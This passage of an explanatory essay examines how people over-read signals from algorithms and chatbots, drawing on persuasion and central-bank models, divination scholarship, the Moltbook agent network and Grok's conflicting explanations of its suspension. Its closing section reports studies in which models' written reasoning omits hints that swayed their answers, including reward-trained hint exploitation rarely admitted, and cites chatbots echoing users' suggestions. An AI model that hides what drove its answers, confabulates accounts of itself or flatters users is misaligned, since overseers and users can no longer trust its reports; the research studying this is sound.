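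A true account can easily lose such a contest. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor has no idea beforehand how good she is. In the example, her chance of success never actually changed. Under that true account, this exact record had a probability of 1.7 percent, and the forecast for her next company is 57 percent. If a persuader claims instead that something changed after the second failure, the probability of the record rises to 8.3 percent and the forecast to 80 percent. The false account fits about five times as well because the persuader chose the turning point after seeing the results. A creator who says that YouTube changed its algorithm just before her views recovered may also be choosing a turning point to fit the results, without meaning to.

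### Why competition tends to neutralise the data

One might expect a rival persuader to correct this. In the model, a rival often just stops people from learning anything. If the city's press officer also wants to convince the resident, each side has to offer a better fit than the other. But a better fit leaves less room to move his belief, as the limits for a resident who starts at 30 percent show:

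| Fit the account must reach | Highest belief the organiser can produce | Lowest belief the press officer can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 22% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The contest can end with an account like "refusals always jump in April, because that is when most renewals fall due". Under that account, the jump was bound to happen whatever the city did, so the fit is 1 and no other account can beat it. The resident goes back to 30 percent and has learned nothing from the jump, even if it was a sign of tampering. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with two or more persuaders, the listener's original belief is always a possible resting point, where no persuader gains by changing their account. Adding persuaders can stop the correct belief from being a resting point. These results assume that the listener will consider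 any account, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam accept is unrealistic.

So competition between persuaders leaves groups where they were in this model, and groups that started far apart stay far apart. The larger danger comes when each group hears only one persuader. Two residents who agreed about everything beforehand, both starting at 30 percent and both having an explanation with a fit of 0.5, could still diverge after the same jump in refusals. The one who listened to the organiser could end up at 60 percent, and the one who listened to the press officer at 0 percent.

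### A test with advisors and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas with pairs of online participants. An advisor and an investor both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years, and knew that it had changed its chief executive once, but not when. The investor had to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The advisor sent the investor an account of the record in three numbers: the year of the change and the chances of success before and after it. Some advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor did not know which of these incentives the advisor had.

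In one version, with 180 advisors and 180 investors, the investors knew that the advisors had no information beyond their own, so they had good reason to ignore the advice. Yet investors whose advisors wanted a high estimate gave estimates about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than investors whose advisors had an incentive to be honest, and those whose advisors wanted a low estimate gave estimates 5.6 points lower. These comparisons held the company's record constant, so interpretation alone had pushed people almost 10 points apart on the same evidence.

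Barron and Fries also tested whether fitting the record better makes an account more persuasive. They gave investors a choice between the human advisor's account and one from a "robot advisor", a simple scripted rule with no AI. The robot's claim about the current chief executive stayed the same, but the experimenters varied how well the rest of its account fitted the record. When it fitted well, investors chose the human's account 7.8 percentage points less often. The human advisors seem to have understood this. When the robot's account fitted better, they improved the fit of their own and made less biased claims, much as Schwartzstein and Sunderam predict.

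In one round, the robot's account was exactly true, yet investors chose the human's account 49 percent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. Some of the human advisors were trying to be accurate, but the truth still had no visible advantage when investors had only ten years of results to check the accounts against. A TikTok user trying to decide whether a video is missing because of censorship or a malfunction may have even less evidence.

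In the model, people switch completely to whichever account fits better, but real investors were only more likely to choose it. Barron and Fries estimate that improving an account's fit by a tenth of the full range raised the chance that an investor would choose it by about 3 percentage points.

The experimenters tried three ways to protect investors, but none brought the average estimate significantly closer to the truth. They told some investors what their advisor stood to gain, asked others to form their own view before hearing any advice, and hid the company's record from the advisors of a third group.

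Revealing the advisor's incentives narrowed the gap between investors with opposite kinds of advisor, because they trusted the advice less. But about 30 percent of the accounts from advisors with a motive to mislead were truthful anyway, and investors could not tell which. After the disclosure, investors did better when the advisor lied but may have done somewhat worse when the advisor told the truth. So if people learn that a company's explanation of its algorithm is self-serving, they may disagree less without becoming more accurate.

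### Whether groups must be irrational to drift apart

In one common case, people reason correctly from the same facts and still draw opposite lessons. Suppose the city refuses to publish the software's code. The tenants' group thinks that agencies mostly hide code when they have something to hide, so after the refusal it doubles its odds that the software is biased. The programmers think that agencies with sound software worry most about people gaming it, so they halve their odds. Both groups apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions because they have different background beliefs about agencies. Fryer and colleagues acknowledge, citing Benoît and Dubra (2014), that such differences could also explain their own results, since no experiment can measure everything a participant believes.

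The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further in *Rational Polarization* (2023), arguing that a rational person can predict which way their own opinion will drift. The standard view rules this out because it holds that if you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should already be more confident today.

His main example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether Haley gets a string of letters that can be completed to a word, such as P?A?ET for "planet", or one that cannot, such as P?G?ER. She has seven seconds to find a word. Suppose she finds the word in half the cases where there is one, or a quarter of all cases. On the standard view, she should be certain there is a word if she finds one, and otherwise lower her confidence to one third. Her average confidence is then ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, which equals the 50 percent she started with.

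Dorst thinks this leaves something out. When she misses a word, the string may still look like a word. He argues that her confidence should then rise to two thirds, even though she can't be sure she has picked up on such a hint. Her average confidence becomes ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓, or about 58 percent. She can foresee this rise before she sees the puzzle. It happens because finding a word is clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous.

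People also use their prior beliefs to find flaws in a study they dislike, as MIT News describes in cases where two studies conflict and both have weaknesses. If the tenants' group searches the city's audit for mistakes and the programmers search the tenants' survey, each group will find some real flaws in the other side's evidence, but flaws that neither group looks for will stay hidden.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the argument on the grounds that Haley needs to decide what she has observed. If she noticed that the string looked like a word, that is an observation, and she should have had a view beforehand about how often such impressions are right. If she did not notice it, it cannot guide her. Once she has a complete set of beliefs about what she might observe, the expected change in her opinion is zero. The post accepts that real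 people cannot keep track of so many possibilities and that their beliefs may therefore drift predictably, but treats this as a sign that they are falling short of full rationality.

A commenter on the post extends the example with a bet. With the numbers above, Haley would sell a one-dollar bet on a word for 50 cents before the puzzle, and would sell the opposite bet afterwards for about 42 cents on average. Someone who bought both would pay about 92 cents on average and be sure to collect a dollar.

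The critics seem to be right about an ideal reasoner, who would not pass up that money. But nobody in the cleaner's building is one, and the two sides largely agree about what people with limited time and memory will do. In an essay for Phenomenal World, Dorst claimed only that the way people actually show these tendencies could be rational, and wrote that he could not establish that it is.

Accepting an account because it fits the facts best is harder to defend. Barron and Fries point out that a listener who does this lets persuaders systematically shift his beliefs in whatever direction they like. A Bayesian would discount the account, expecting the persuader to have tailored it to the facts.

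Residents at 92 and 8 percent may each think the other side is lying or stupid. Yet both could have reached their view by making a reasonable guess about each unclear letter and then forgetting that it was a guess.

### Applying the models to AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI system. Fryer and colleagues tested how people read research summaries, and Barron and Fries used an invented company. It is reasonable to guess that people treat a chatbot's odd answer or a missing post in the same way, but these studies did not test that. They also did not test whether competing explanations of a real algorithm cancel out, or whether opposing groups who watch the same algorithm grow further apart in their views.

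Researchers could find out with the experiment on purpose-built feeds described in the previous section. They could build a ranking algorithm, recruit people who suspect it of favouring the left and people who don't, and show both groups the same posts. After each pair of posts, participants would say what the ranking suggested and how strongly they now believed the algorithm was biased. A comparison group would state its beliefs twice without seeing any posts, to measure how much answers change on their own.

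Some of the models' assumptions fit AI systems badly. Both models treat the truth as fixed, but companies change their systems, sometimes without telling anyone, so two clear signals a month apart may concern different software. The double-updating model also treats signals as independent. A thousand people sharing one screenshot of a chatbot's answer have still provided only one signal, and it is easy to count it many times. (People may also react to a widely shared signal because they expect everyone else to react, which is a separate problem.)

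Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners depend on persuaders for explanations, but social media users often come up with their own. These users may be harder to persuade if their theory fits the facts well. They may also be more stubborn if it fits too well, like the participants who kept adding factors to a failing theory until almost nothing could count against it.

The simplest explanation for a disagreement may be that the groups saw different things. Feeds and chatbots often give different people different results, so one group may have seen far more suspicious cases than the other. It is worth checking whether both groups saw the same evidence before blaming biased interpretation.

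### When clear signals bring groups together

Clear signals can bring even badly divided groups back onto the same side. A tenant who is 92 percent sure of unfairness puts the odds at 12 to 1. Four clear signals of fairness in a row halve those odds to 6, 3, 1.5 and then 0.75, which leaves her 43 percent sure. From then on she reads ambiguous signals as signs of fairness too. But if ambiguous signals arrive in between, each one cancels a clear one, and she may never fall below 50 percent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach a similar result for persuasion: additional clear data limits what a persuader can achieve, while additional ambiguous data gives the persuader more freedom.

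This is why releasing more information about a system can fail to settle a dispute. Suppose a user in the feed experiment suspects the algorithm of favouring the left, when it actually ranks by writing quality. Out of 100 pairs of posts, 71 fit both theories and so can't show which is right, while 29 contradict the suspicion. A user who treats every pair that fits the suspicion as support will count 71 pairs for political bias and 29 against. Seeing another thousand pairs would only make the mistake look better supported, so it would work much better to show the user only the pairs on which the two theories disagree.

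People also have to agree that a signal is clear, which is easier before they know which side it supports. Before the residents see the agency's monthly refusal figures, they could write down which results would favour the tenants' group and which the programmers. They would also have to list the results that would favour neither side, so that nobody could claim them later.

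## Why people read too much into an authority's signals

People who disagree about what a signal means can still all over-read it, giving it more weight or more intended meaning than its information supports. A trader may act on a central banker's passing remark because other traders will, even if none of them thinks the remark was well informed. Over-reading can also happen when nobody else will see the signal, as when someone alone with a chatbot takes an odd phrase for a message.

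The trader may correctly predict what other people will do, but the chatbot user is wrong about where the phrase came from. Economists have modeled the trader's problem precisely and tested the model in the laboratory. The most useful comparison for the chatbot user's problem comes from scholars who study divination.

### When everyone watches the same signal

The model comes from *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002). The paper starts from the economist John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

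As an invented example, suppose all the landlords in a street know that a popular chatbot puts the market rent for a two-room flat at 1,000 euros. Each landlord also has some private knowledge, such as what the last tenant was willing to pay. One landlord's own knowledge suggests 900. She wants to charge what the flat is worth, but she also wants to stay close to what the others charge. In the model, she sets:

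rent = (1 − r) × her best guess of the true value + r × her best guess of the others' average rent

The number r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she wants to match the others. Her choice also depends on the precision of each signal, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. If a is the precision of the public signal and b the precision of her private one, Morris and Shin show that:

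weight on the public signal = a / (a + b(1 − r))

Her private signal gets the rest of the weight. If the two signals are equally precise (a = b = 1) and she cares only about the true value (r = 0), each signal gets a weight of 0.5 and she charges 950 euros. If r is 0.8 instead, the chatbot's figure gets a weight of 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, and she charges 983 euros.

The extra weight comes from thinking about what the others think. Their private errors cancel out, so their average guess should lie halfway between the chatbot's figure and the true value. Her own guess of the true value is 950, so she expects their average guess to be 975. She expects them, in turn, to put everyone else's average guess at 987.50. Each further step of this reasoning brings her closer to the chatbot's figure of 1,000, because that figure is the only information she knows they all share.

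Morris and Shin emphasise that nobody in the model is irrational, but the street's average rent still ends up further from the true value. If the true value is 900 euros, the chatbot's figure is 100 euros too high. Landlords who cared only about the true value would charge 950 on average, while landlords with r = 0.8 charge 983. The landlords' private errors cancel out across the street, but the chatbot's error doesn't because it raises every rent.

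### When a public signal does harm

Morris and Shin concluded from this that more precise public information can sometimes leave people further from the truth. Many readers took this result as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the same model mostly supports openness.

The formulas in the two papers give these results for the landlords. The private signal has a precision of 1 throughout, and the error is the average squared distance between a rent and the true value.

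| Precision of the public signal | Error if people care only about the truth | Error if they also want to match (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 0.89 | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

In the last column, more precise public information makes things worse only until its precision reaches 0.12, and every improvement after that helps. Svensson shows that this turning point is (2r − 1)(1 − r) times the precision of the private signal, and so never more than one eighth of it. If r is 0.5 or less, better public information never does harm. A central bank with a large research staff is very likely at least an eighth as well informed as a single trader, and Svensson cites evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts are better than private ones.

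The threshold is higher if the choice is between publishing and staying silent. In the table, the public signal needs a precision of 0.6 before people do as well with it as without it. This threshold is 2r − 1 times the private precision. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply but pointed out that the threshold can be quite high when people care mostly about matching each other. With r = 0.95, for instance, the public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise as what each person already knows.

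Svensson's defence therefore depends on the authority being well informed. That is a fair assumption for a central bank talking about interest rates, but less so for a chatbot that answers questions about everything. The chatbot may have much better information than the landlords about rents across the country, but much worse information about rents on their own street.

Another objection is that Morris and Shin judge the outcome only by how close people get to the truth. They do so because in their model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. The economist Michael Woodford argued in 2005 that agreement may be valuable in itself, and Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, note that the harmful result disappears if that value is counted. Engineers who all adopt a chatbot's definition of a technical term may well benefit from agreeing, even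 if the definition is slightly wrong, but agreement is worth much less when the question is whether a senator lied.

### When the signal repeats what people already believe

The basic model assumes that the public signal and people's private signals have unrelated errors. Morris and colleagues dropped that assumption in their reply. In their example, a central bank has two sources, one of which contains the same mistake that people make. With r = 0.5 and one plausible strength for the shared mistake, people's average squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources. If the bank ignores the source with the shared mistake, its announcement is less precise, but people's error falls to 0.35.

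Svensson replied that it is more reasonable to assume the bank picks up the shared error at half that strength, in which case publishing the best estimate is better. The result therefore depends on how much of the public's error the authority picks up.

Language models learn from text that the public wrote and read, so a popular misconception may be in both the model's answer and the user's memory, and the user may take the agreement as confirmation. Morris and colleagues warned of a similar problem for central banks. The more successfully a bank shapes what the market believes, the more it will "see merely its own reflection" when it looks to the market for information.

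*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models a loop of this kind, in which AI systems take in beliefs they helped create. If the system updates quickly, it tracks what people currently believe, including beliefs that members of a group have reinforced by talking mostly to each other. The majority group's beliefs have the most influence. A user who checks an idea against the chatbot may therefore be checking it against beliefs that came from their own group.

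### What people did in the laboratory

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, turned the model into a game for 126 people, mainly students in Strasbourg. In groups of seven, they tried to guess a hidden number. Each player got a private hint and a hint shared with the whole group. Players lost some money for being far from the number and much more for being far from the others' average guess, which put r at 0.85.

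In the twelve groups where both hints were equally accurate, accuracy alone would justify a weight of 0.5 on the shared hint. The model predicts a weight of 0.87, but players gave the shared hint 0.68, so they over-read it about half as much as the model predicts. Cornand and Heinemann (2014), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information*, found the same pattern and concluded that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about what others believe.

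Baeriswyl and Cornand also tested two ways of reducing the effect. When only five of the seven players saw the shared hint, its average weight across the group fell to 0.48. Almost all of that drop came from the two players who did not see it, since the other five still gave it a weight of 0.67. When every player saw a slightly different, blurred version of the hint, the weight fell to 0.50. In the version published in 2014, they concluded that both methods work, though less well than the theory predicts.

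A later experiment raises doubts about how much of this has to do with other people. In *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests* (2015), Baeriswyl and Cornand had 108 people make two decisions in each round. They first estimated the hidden number, with no reward for matching anyone, and then played the matching game. The private hint was always within 10 of the number, while the accuracy of the shared hint varied. The table shows the weight people put on the shared hint. The matching-game weights come from the twelve groups where r was 0.85.

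| Shared hint | Estimating: correct weight | Estimating: actual weight | Matching: predicted weight | Matching: actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (within 20) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Equal (within 10) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Good (within 5) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The effect of other people is clearest in the row for equal hints, where players weighted the shared hint almost perfectly when only estimating but raised its weight to 0.75 when they had to match the group. But even when nobody else's guess mattered, players gave the poor hint more than three times the correct weight, and they gave the good hint too little. They knew which hint was better but did not adjust enough for the difference, and Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that this error matters more than overreaction caused by the wish to match.

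If people treat AI systems the same way, they will trust the unreliable ones too much and the reliable ones too little, whether or not anyone else is watching. The players had an advantage over most chatbot users, because the experimenters told them how accurate each hint was.

### From central banks to AI systems

Morris and Shin built their model for central banks, and nobody in these experiments was reacting to an AI system. The model applies best where an AI system gives everyone the same output, everyone knows this, and people gain by acting alike. A credibility label on a news story meets at least the first condition. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) treats such labels as a public signal and notes that the system's single prediction for each story enters every reader's judgement. A wrong label therefore pushes all readers the same way, whereas readers who misjudge a story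 on their own may correct one another.

Chatbots fit less well because their answers vary with the user and the wording of the question. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, argue that private advice, unlike shared advice, cannot serve as a common reference point. They had 129 people play firms in groups of three, each choosing how much to produce over 25 rounds. An algorithm gave some groups shared advice and others individual advice. Players moved towards the individual advice faster, possibly because it better suited their own position.

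A system can still influence a whole group without sending everyone the same signal. In one version of the experiment, the algorithm gave each player private advice that was secretly biased towards producing less. The players produced less and earned more than they would have in a fully competitive market, at the expense of the imaginary customers. They didn't have to guess what the others had heard, because all the advice was biased in the same direction. Rebholz and colleagues compare their work with RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords and allegedly let them raise rents together.

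A private answer can also become public when someone posts a screenshot of it. Hüning and Meub model a similar process for central banks, in which some people hear an announcement directly and others learn of it later from the media or from the first group's actions. The first group gives the announcement even more weight than in the original model, because they expect the second group to react too. An activist who finds an embarrassing chatbot answer may likewise treat it as important mainly because they expect it to spread.

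Morris and Shin show that people give a public signal too little weight when they gain by doing the opposite of everyone else. Drivers, for example, want the road that others avoid. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a two-road game with a daily broadcast, in which people took the less crowded road while AI agents built on the same model stayed away from it. If many people hand such choices to copies of one model, the copies may all interpret a public message the same way, whereas people's own varied interpretations would have spread them out.

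### Finding a message where there is none

The other kind of over-reading can happen without an audience. Someone tries to work out why a system produced a particular output and, not knowing, assumes a human reason, often one they would have had themselves.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as ones about risk or sharing money, and to predict what an AI would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People's individual predictions also closely followed their own choices, so those who preferred a safe option tended to expect the AI to choose it too. The experiment shows people assuming that a system is more like them than it is, though it did not test whether they see hidden messages.

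Scholars of divination describe how such assumptions can become beliefs that a whole community shares. In *Deus ex machina*, Keane and Shapiro (2023) compare chatbots with the divination that traditionalists practise on the Indonesian island of Sumba, which includes reading animal entrails. People there save it for worrying situations in which they are unsure what to do, especially in morals or politics, and don't use it for ordinary farming or technical questions. Nobody tries to explain how it works, and Keane and Shapiro think this opacity is part of its power.

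*Omens and algorithms* (Kahn, 2018) describes a lecture in which the sociologist Elena Esposito compared algorithmic prediction to divination. Both offer only a "what", while science tries to explain why something happens. A farmer in the ancient world wanted to know when to plant, and a bank today wants to know which payment is fraudulent. She also asked who the priests are, meaning the people who know how to interpret an algorithm's predictions.

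*Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) adds that predictive algorithms bring the future into the present. If a benefits agency stops a payment because its software predicts fraud next year, the prediction affects the recipient now, even if the fraud never happens.

### How a remark becomes an omen

An invented case shows how these parts work together. A tenant in the cleaner's building asks the city's chatbot whether to appeal against a refusal, and it answers, "Many applicants find that patience is rewarded." She shows the reply to a tenants' group organiser, who takes it as a leak from inside the agency and says the city is about to reverse its policy.

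The tenant can't find out why the chatbot produced that sentence, so she can't easily rule out that somebody meant something by it. The sentence is also vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The organiser can claim to have been right if the city changes its policy within a year, and can say the tenants haven't been patient enough if it doesn't. Turning the vague sentence into a specific claim also gives the organiser some standing in the building. If the claim fails, people can blame the organiser's interpretation and keep their faith in the chatbot.

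Each part makes the others more effective. If the agency published the reason for the chatbot's remark, nobody would need an interpreter. A plain answer such as "You have until 3 May to appeal" would leave the organiser little to interpret, even if the chatbot's workings stayed secret. Without an organiser, the tenant might have forgotten the remark by the evening. Once she accepts the organiser's interpretation, she may also count it as evidence, as in the double updating described earlier.

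Many people can interpret an authority's signals for others, including the consultants who explain YouTube's algorithm to creators. Sometimes the chatbot itself does this, as when users asked Grok, X's chatbot, why X had suspended it.

This makes the central bankers' remedy harder to apply to AI. Blurring the shared hint reduced over-reading in Baeriswyl and Cornand's experiment because players could no longer be sure what the others had seen. But the players knew the blur was random, so they had no reason to look for a hidden intention in it. An AI system that gives vague answers on a sensitive subject might well stop people from rallying around one figure while giving interpreters more room to read intentions into its answers.

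### Where the comparison with divination fails

Ancient diviners assumed that the future already existed and that the gods knew it. Esposito, whose argument Kahn reports, points out that an algorithm can only project from its data and cannot show what will happen once people act on its prediction. If a city sends more police to a district because of a forecast, officers may record more crime there, and the forecast will seem more accurate than it was.

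People can also test an algorithm in ways they can't test an omen. A diviner has only one set of entrails to read, but a researcher could put the tenant's question to the chatbot a hundred times in new conversations. If the line about patience turned up in three of the answers, while others recommended a prompt appeal, the city was probably not sending her a message. If it turned up every time, somebody might have written it into the chatbot's instructions, and the researcher could ask the agency about that.

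The comparison also needs some care in calling the output ambiguous. Keane and Shapiro complain that chatbots speak in certainties, as if each question had just one answer. A typical chatbot answer is fluent and clear, but it is unclear whether anybody meant anything by it. Chatbots also respond to follow-up questions, while entrails stay the same whatever theory their reader has. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a phrase was a sign has already put the idea into the conversation, and the next answer may build on it.

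Finally, there may be a real human intention behind the output. Cicero, a sceptic of divination, worried that charlatans would use it to manipulate people. Keane and Shapiro see the same danger in what they call godbots, which answer in the voice of a religious figure. Several speak as Krishna, and some of these have advised killing unbelievers and supporting India's ruling party. A user who suspects an agenda behind such advice isn't necessarily reading too much into it. But it would be a mistake to attribute the agenda to Krishna, or to the software, without asking who built the app, what instructions they gave it and what text the model learned from.

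Some religious uses involve no deception. In a Nuremberg church service that used ChatGPT, a bearded avatar told worshippers not to fear death. The congregation could find the sermon moving without believing the software had received a revelation, much as people value a prayer a stranger wrote.

People who come to believe that a chatbot has a message for them deserve some care. If Keane and Shapiro are right, people look for such messages mostly when they are under stress or feel they have lost control, so someone who believes this may be grieving, ill or frightened. Ridicule would not help with that, and could leave them wanting to talk only to the chatbot. A friend can take the distress seriously without accepting the message as real. Someone who is losing sleep or becoming afraid needs help from other people more than an argument about language models.

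Keane and Shapiro want chatbots to present some of the evidence behind an answer and make clear that they are giving only probabilities. Both changes would help users see the human sources of the text. But in the experiment with hidden numbers, people knew exactly how inaccurate the poor hint was and still relied on it too much, which suggests that knowing a signal's accuracy is not enough to stop people from giving it too much weight.

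### Moltbook

In early 2026, a large audience tried to interpret the behaviour of AI systems that seemed to be talking among themselves on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (language-model programs that can carry out tasks on their own). The agents post in topical forums, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and describes their interactions as having no human participants.

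Agents on Moltbook claimed to be conscious, promoted a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which investigated whether people had been involved, reports that media coverage presented these acts as the agents' own decisions.

The investigation used the timing of posts to look for signs of human involvement. Posts tend to come at regular intervals when an agent runs by itself, and at irregular intervals when a person keeps prompting it. The claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the promotion of cryptocurrency all started with agents that posted irregularly. Four of the six phenomena the investigation traced showed strong signs of human involvement.

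A second test came when human operators had to restore their agents' access to the site by hand. Themes that needed people to keep them going should have become rarer afterwards, while themes that agents could spread among themselves should have survived. The themes that people had started fell to between 14 and 40 percent of their earlier prevalence. *The Moltbook Illusion* concludes that the claims of consciousness, the religion and the manifestos were probably human performances staged through AI agents, and that they spread because audiences were "primed to find evidence of AI sentience".

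This evidence is good but indirect, because neither test shows what a particular operator typed. Irregular timing can have other causes, such as a server that keeps failing, and a fashionable topic may fade within weeks without any interruption. The two tests are more convincing together, because a faulty server wouldn't explain why the same themes later declined more than others.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) studied interactions between agents on the site and found no evidence of consciousness or deeply reciprocal conversation. The influential agents were mostly those that provided useful services to others, such as helping them connect. These findings are much less dramatic than the headlines, but they are based on a large number of interactions rather than the few posts that people chose to share.

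The posts were poor evidence either way on whether an AI system could be conscious, since a person can tell an agent to claim consciousness whether or not it has any experiences. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio of such a post is close to 1.

Both kinds of over-reading probably contributed to the excitement. Readers saw intentions in text that a person may have ordered, and the posts mattered more because everyone else was discussing them. Deciding that people had staged everything on Moltbook would also be over-reading, because two of the six phenomena did not show strong signs of human involvement and some content kept spreading after the interruption. A screenshot doesn't show who controlled the agent or what they had told it to do, and a reader would need to know both to judge a particular post.

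## What an AI system's account of itself can settle

An obvious way to find out why an AI system did something is to ask it. Its answer is a self-explanation, its account of what caused its behaviour. In August 2025 many people asked Grok why X had suspended it and got answers that could not all be true.

On Monday 11 August, users noticed that X had suspended Grok's account. It stayed down for around 20 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again*. Elon Musk, who owned X and whose company xAI built Grok, posted, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" Once the account was back, users asked Grok what had happened. The table shows some of the replies that The Daily Beast, Gizmodo (2025) and BOOM collected, along with one from an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*.

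| Who received the reply | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| A user who asked why X had taken the account down | "Inappropriate posts", which xAI had since removed |
| Several other users | Grok's statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza |
| A French-speaking user | Quoting US statistics on homicide by race |
| A Portuguese-speaking user | Bugs or mass reports |
| An AFP reporter | A July update loosened its filters, and its blunt replies about Gaza then triggered hate-speech flags |
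| A user who asked whether the suspension was true | None, because there had been no suspension |

Musk then called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that the chatbot did not really know the cause. X gave no official explanation. When The Daily Beast asked xAI for comment, the company pointed to Musk's post.

Musk's statement doesn't rule out the Gaza story, because he didn't say what the error was. If an automatic filter had wrongly suspended the account after many users reported a post about Gaza, both accounts of the suspension would be right. He also had an obvious interest in making the episode sound trivial.

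Several news outlets treated the chatbot's replies as testimony. The Daily Beast wrote that Grok "itself admitted" to hate speech. Gizmodo attributed the phrase "inappropriate posts" to X, although the only source it quoted for the phrase was Grok. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quoted a long reply in which the chatbot called the reason unclear. The article then added that "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" that its Gaza comments were to blame. A reader could easily mistake this for a second source, but both accounts came from the same chatbot. PC Gamer dismissed the replies as parroting the kind of reason people give for a suspension, but it also called the suspension "obviously just an accident" with only Musk's word as evidence.

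### Why Grok could not be relied on to know

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text so far and what it learned in training. When someone asks why it gave an earlier answer, it writes the explanation in the same way, and nothing guarantees that the explanation draws on whatever caused the first answer. In a new conversation, the calculations behind the earlier answer are gone. The model can still write a plausible explanation without any information about the case, because it has learned from a great many human explanations.

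Grok also faced a more basic problem, since the users were asking about a decision that X had made. Even with perfect insight into its own calculations, Grok would have needed X's moderation records, or a statement from someone who had seen them, to identify who or what had suspended the account.

The wording of the question may have mattered too. One user asked why X had taken the account down and got a reason, while another asked whether the account had really been suspended and got a denial. Two replies can't prove that the wording made the difference, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions. But there is other evidence that chatbots tend to go along with what a question suggests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. The AI Weirdness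 post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT to revisit a conversation in which it supposedly urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real causes. A moderator at X might also misremember why she suspended an account, but she would at least know whether she had suspended it.

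### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems like a better source than an explanation produced afterwards. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually caused the answer. They can test this by introducing a known cause and checking whether it appears in the reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged what had influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so readers could not take length as a sign that the account was complete.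 In a related test, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer. Young checked in two ways whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

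| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
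| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 percent for the same 10,276 cases. Their results differed most for the professor hint, probably because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not give the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B has mentioned the hint without stating that it affected the answer.

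By Sonnet's count, individual models' rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and were only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, almost double its result in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the studies. It would therefore be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the share of AI reasoning that is honest.

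The low rate for the first hint also calls for some caution, because a model that switched its answer by accident would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. That hint changed only about 11 percent of the models' answers, so accidental switches could make up a larger share of its cases than of the other hints' cases.

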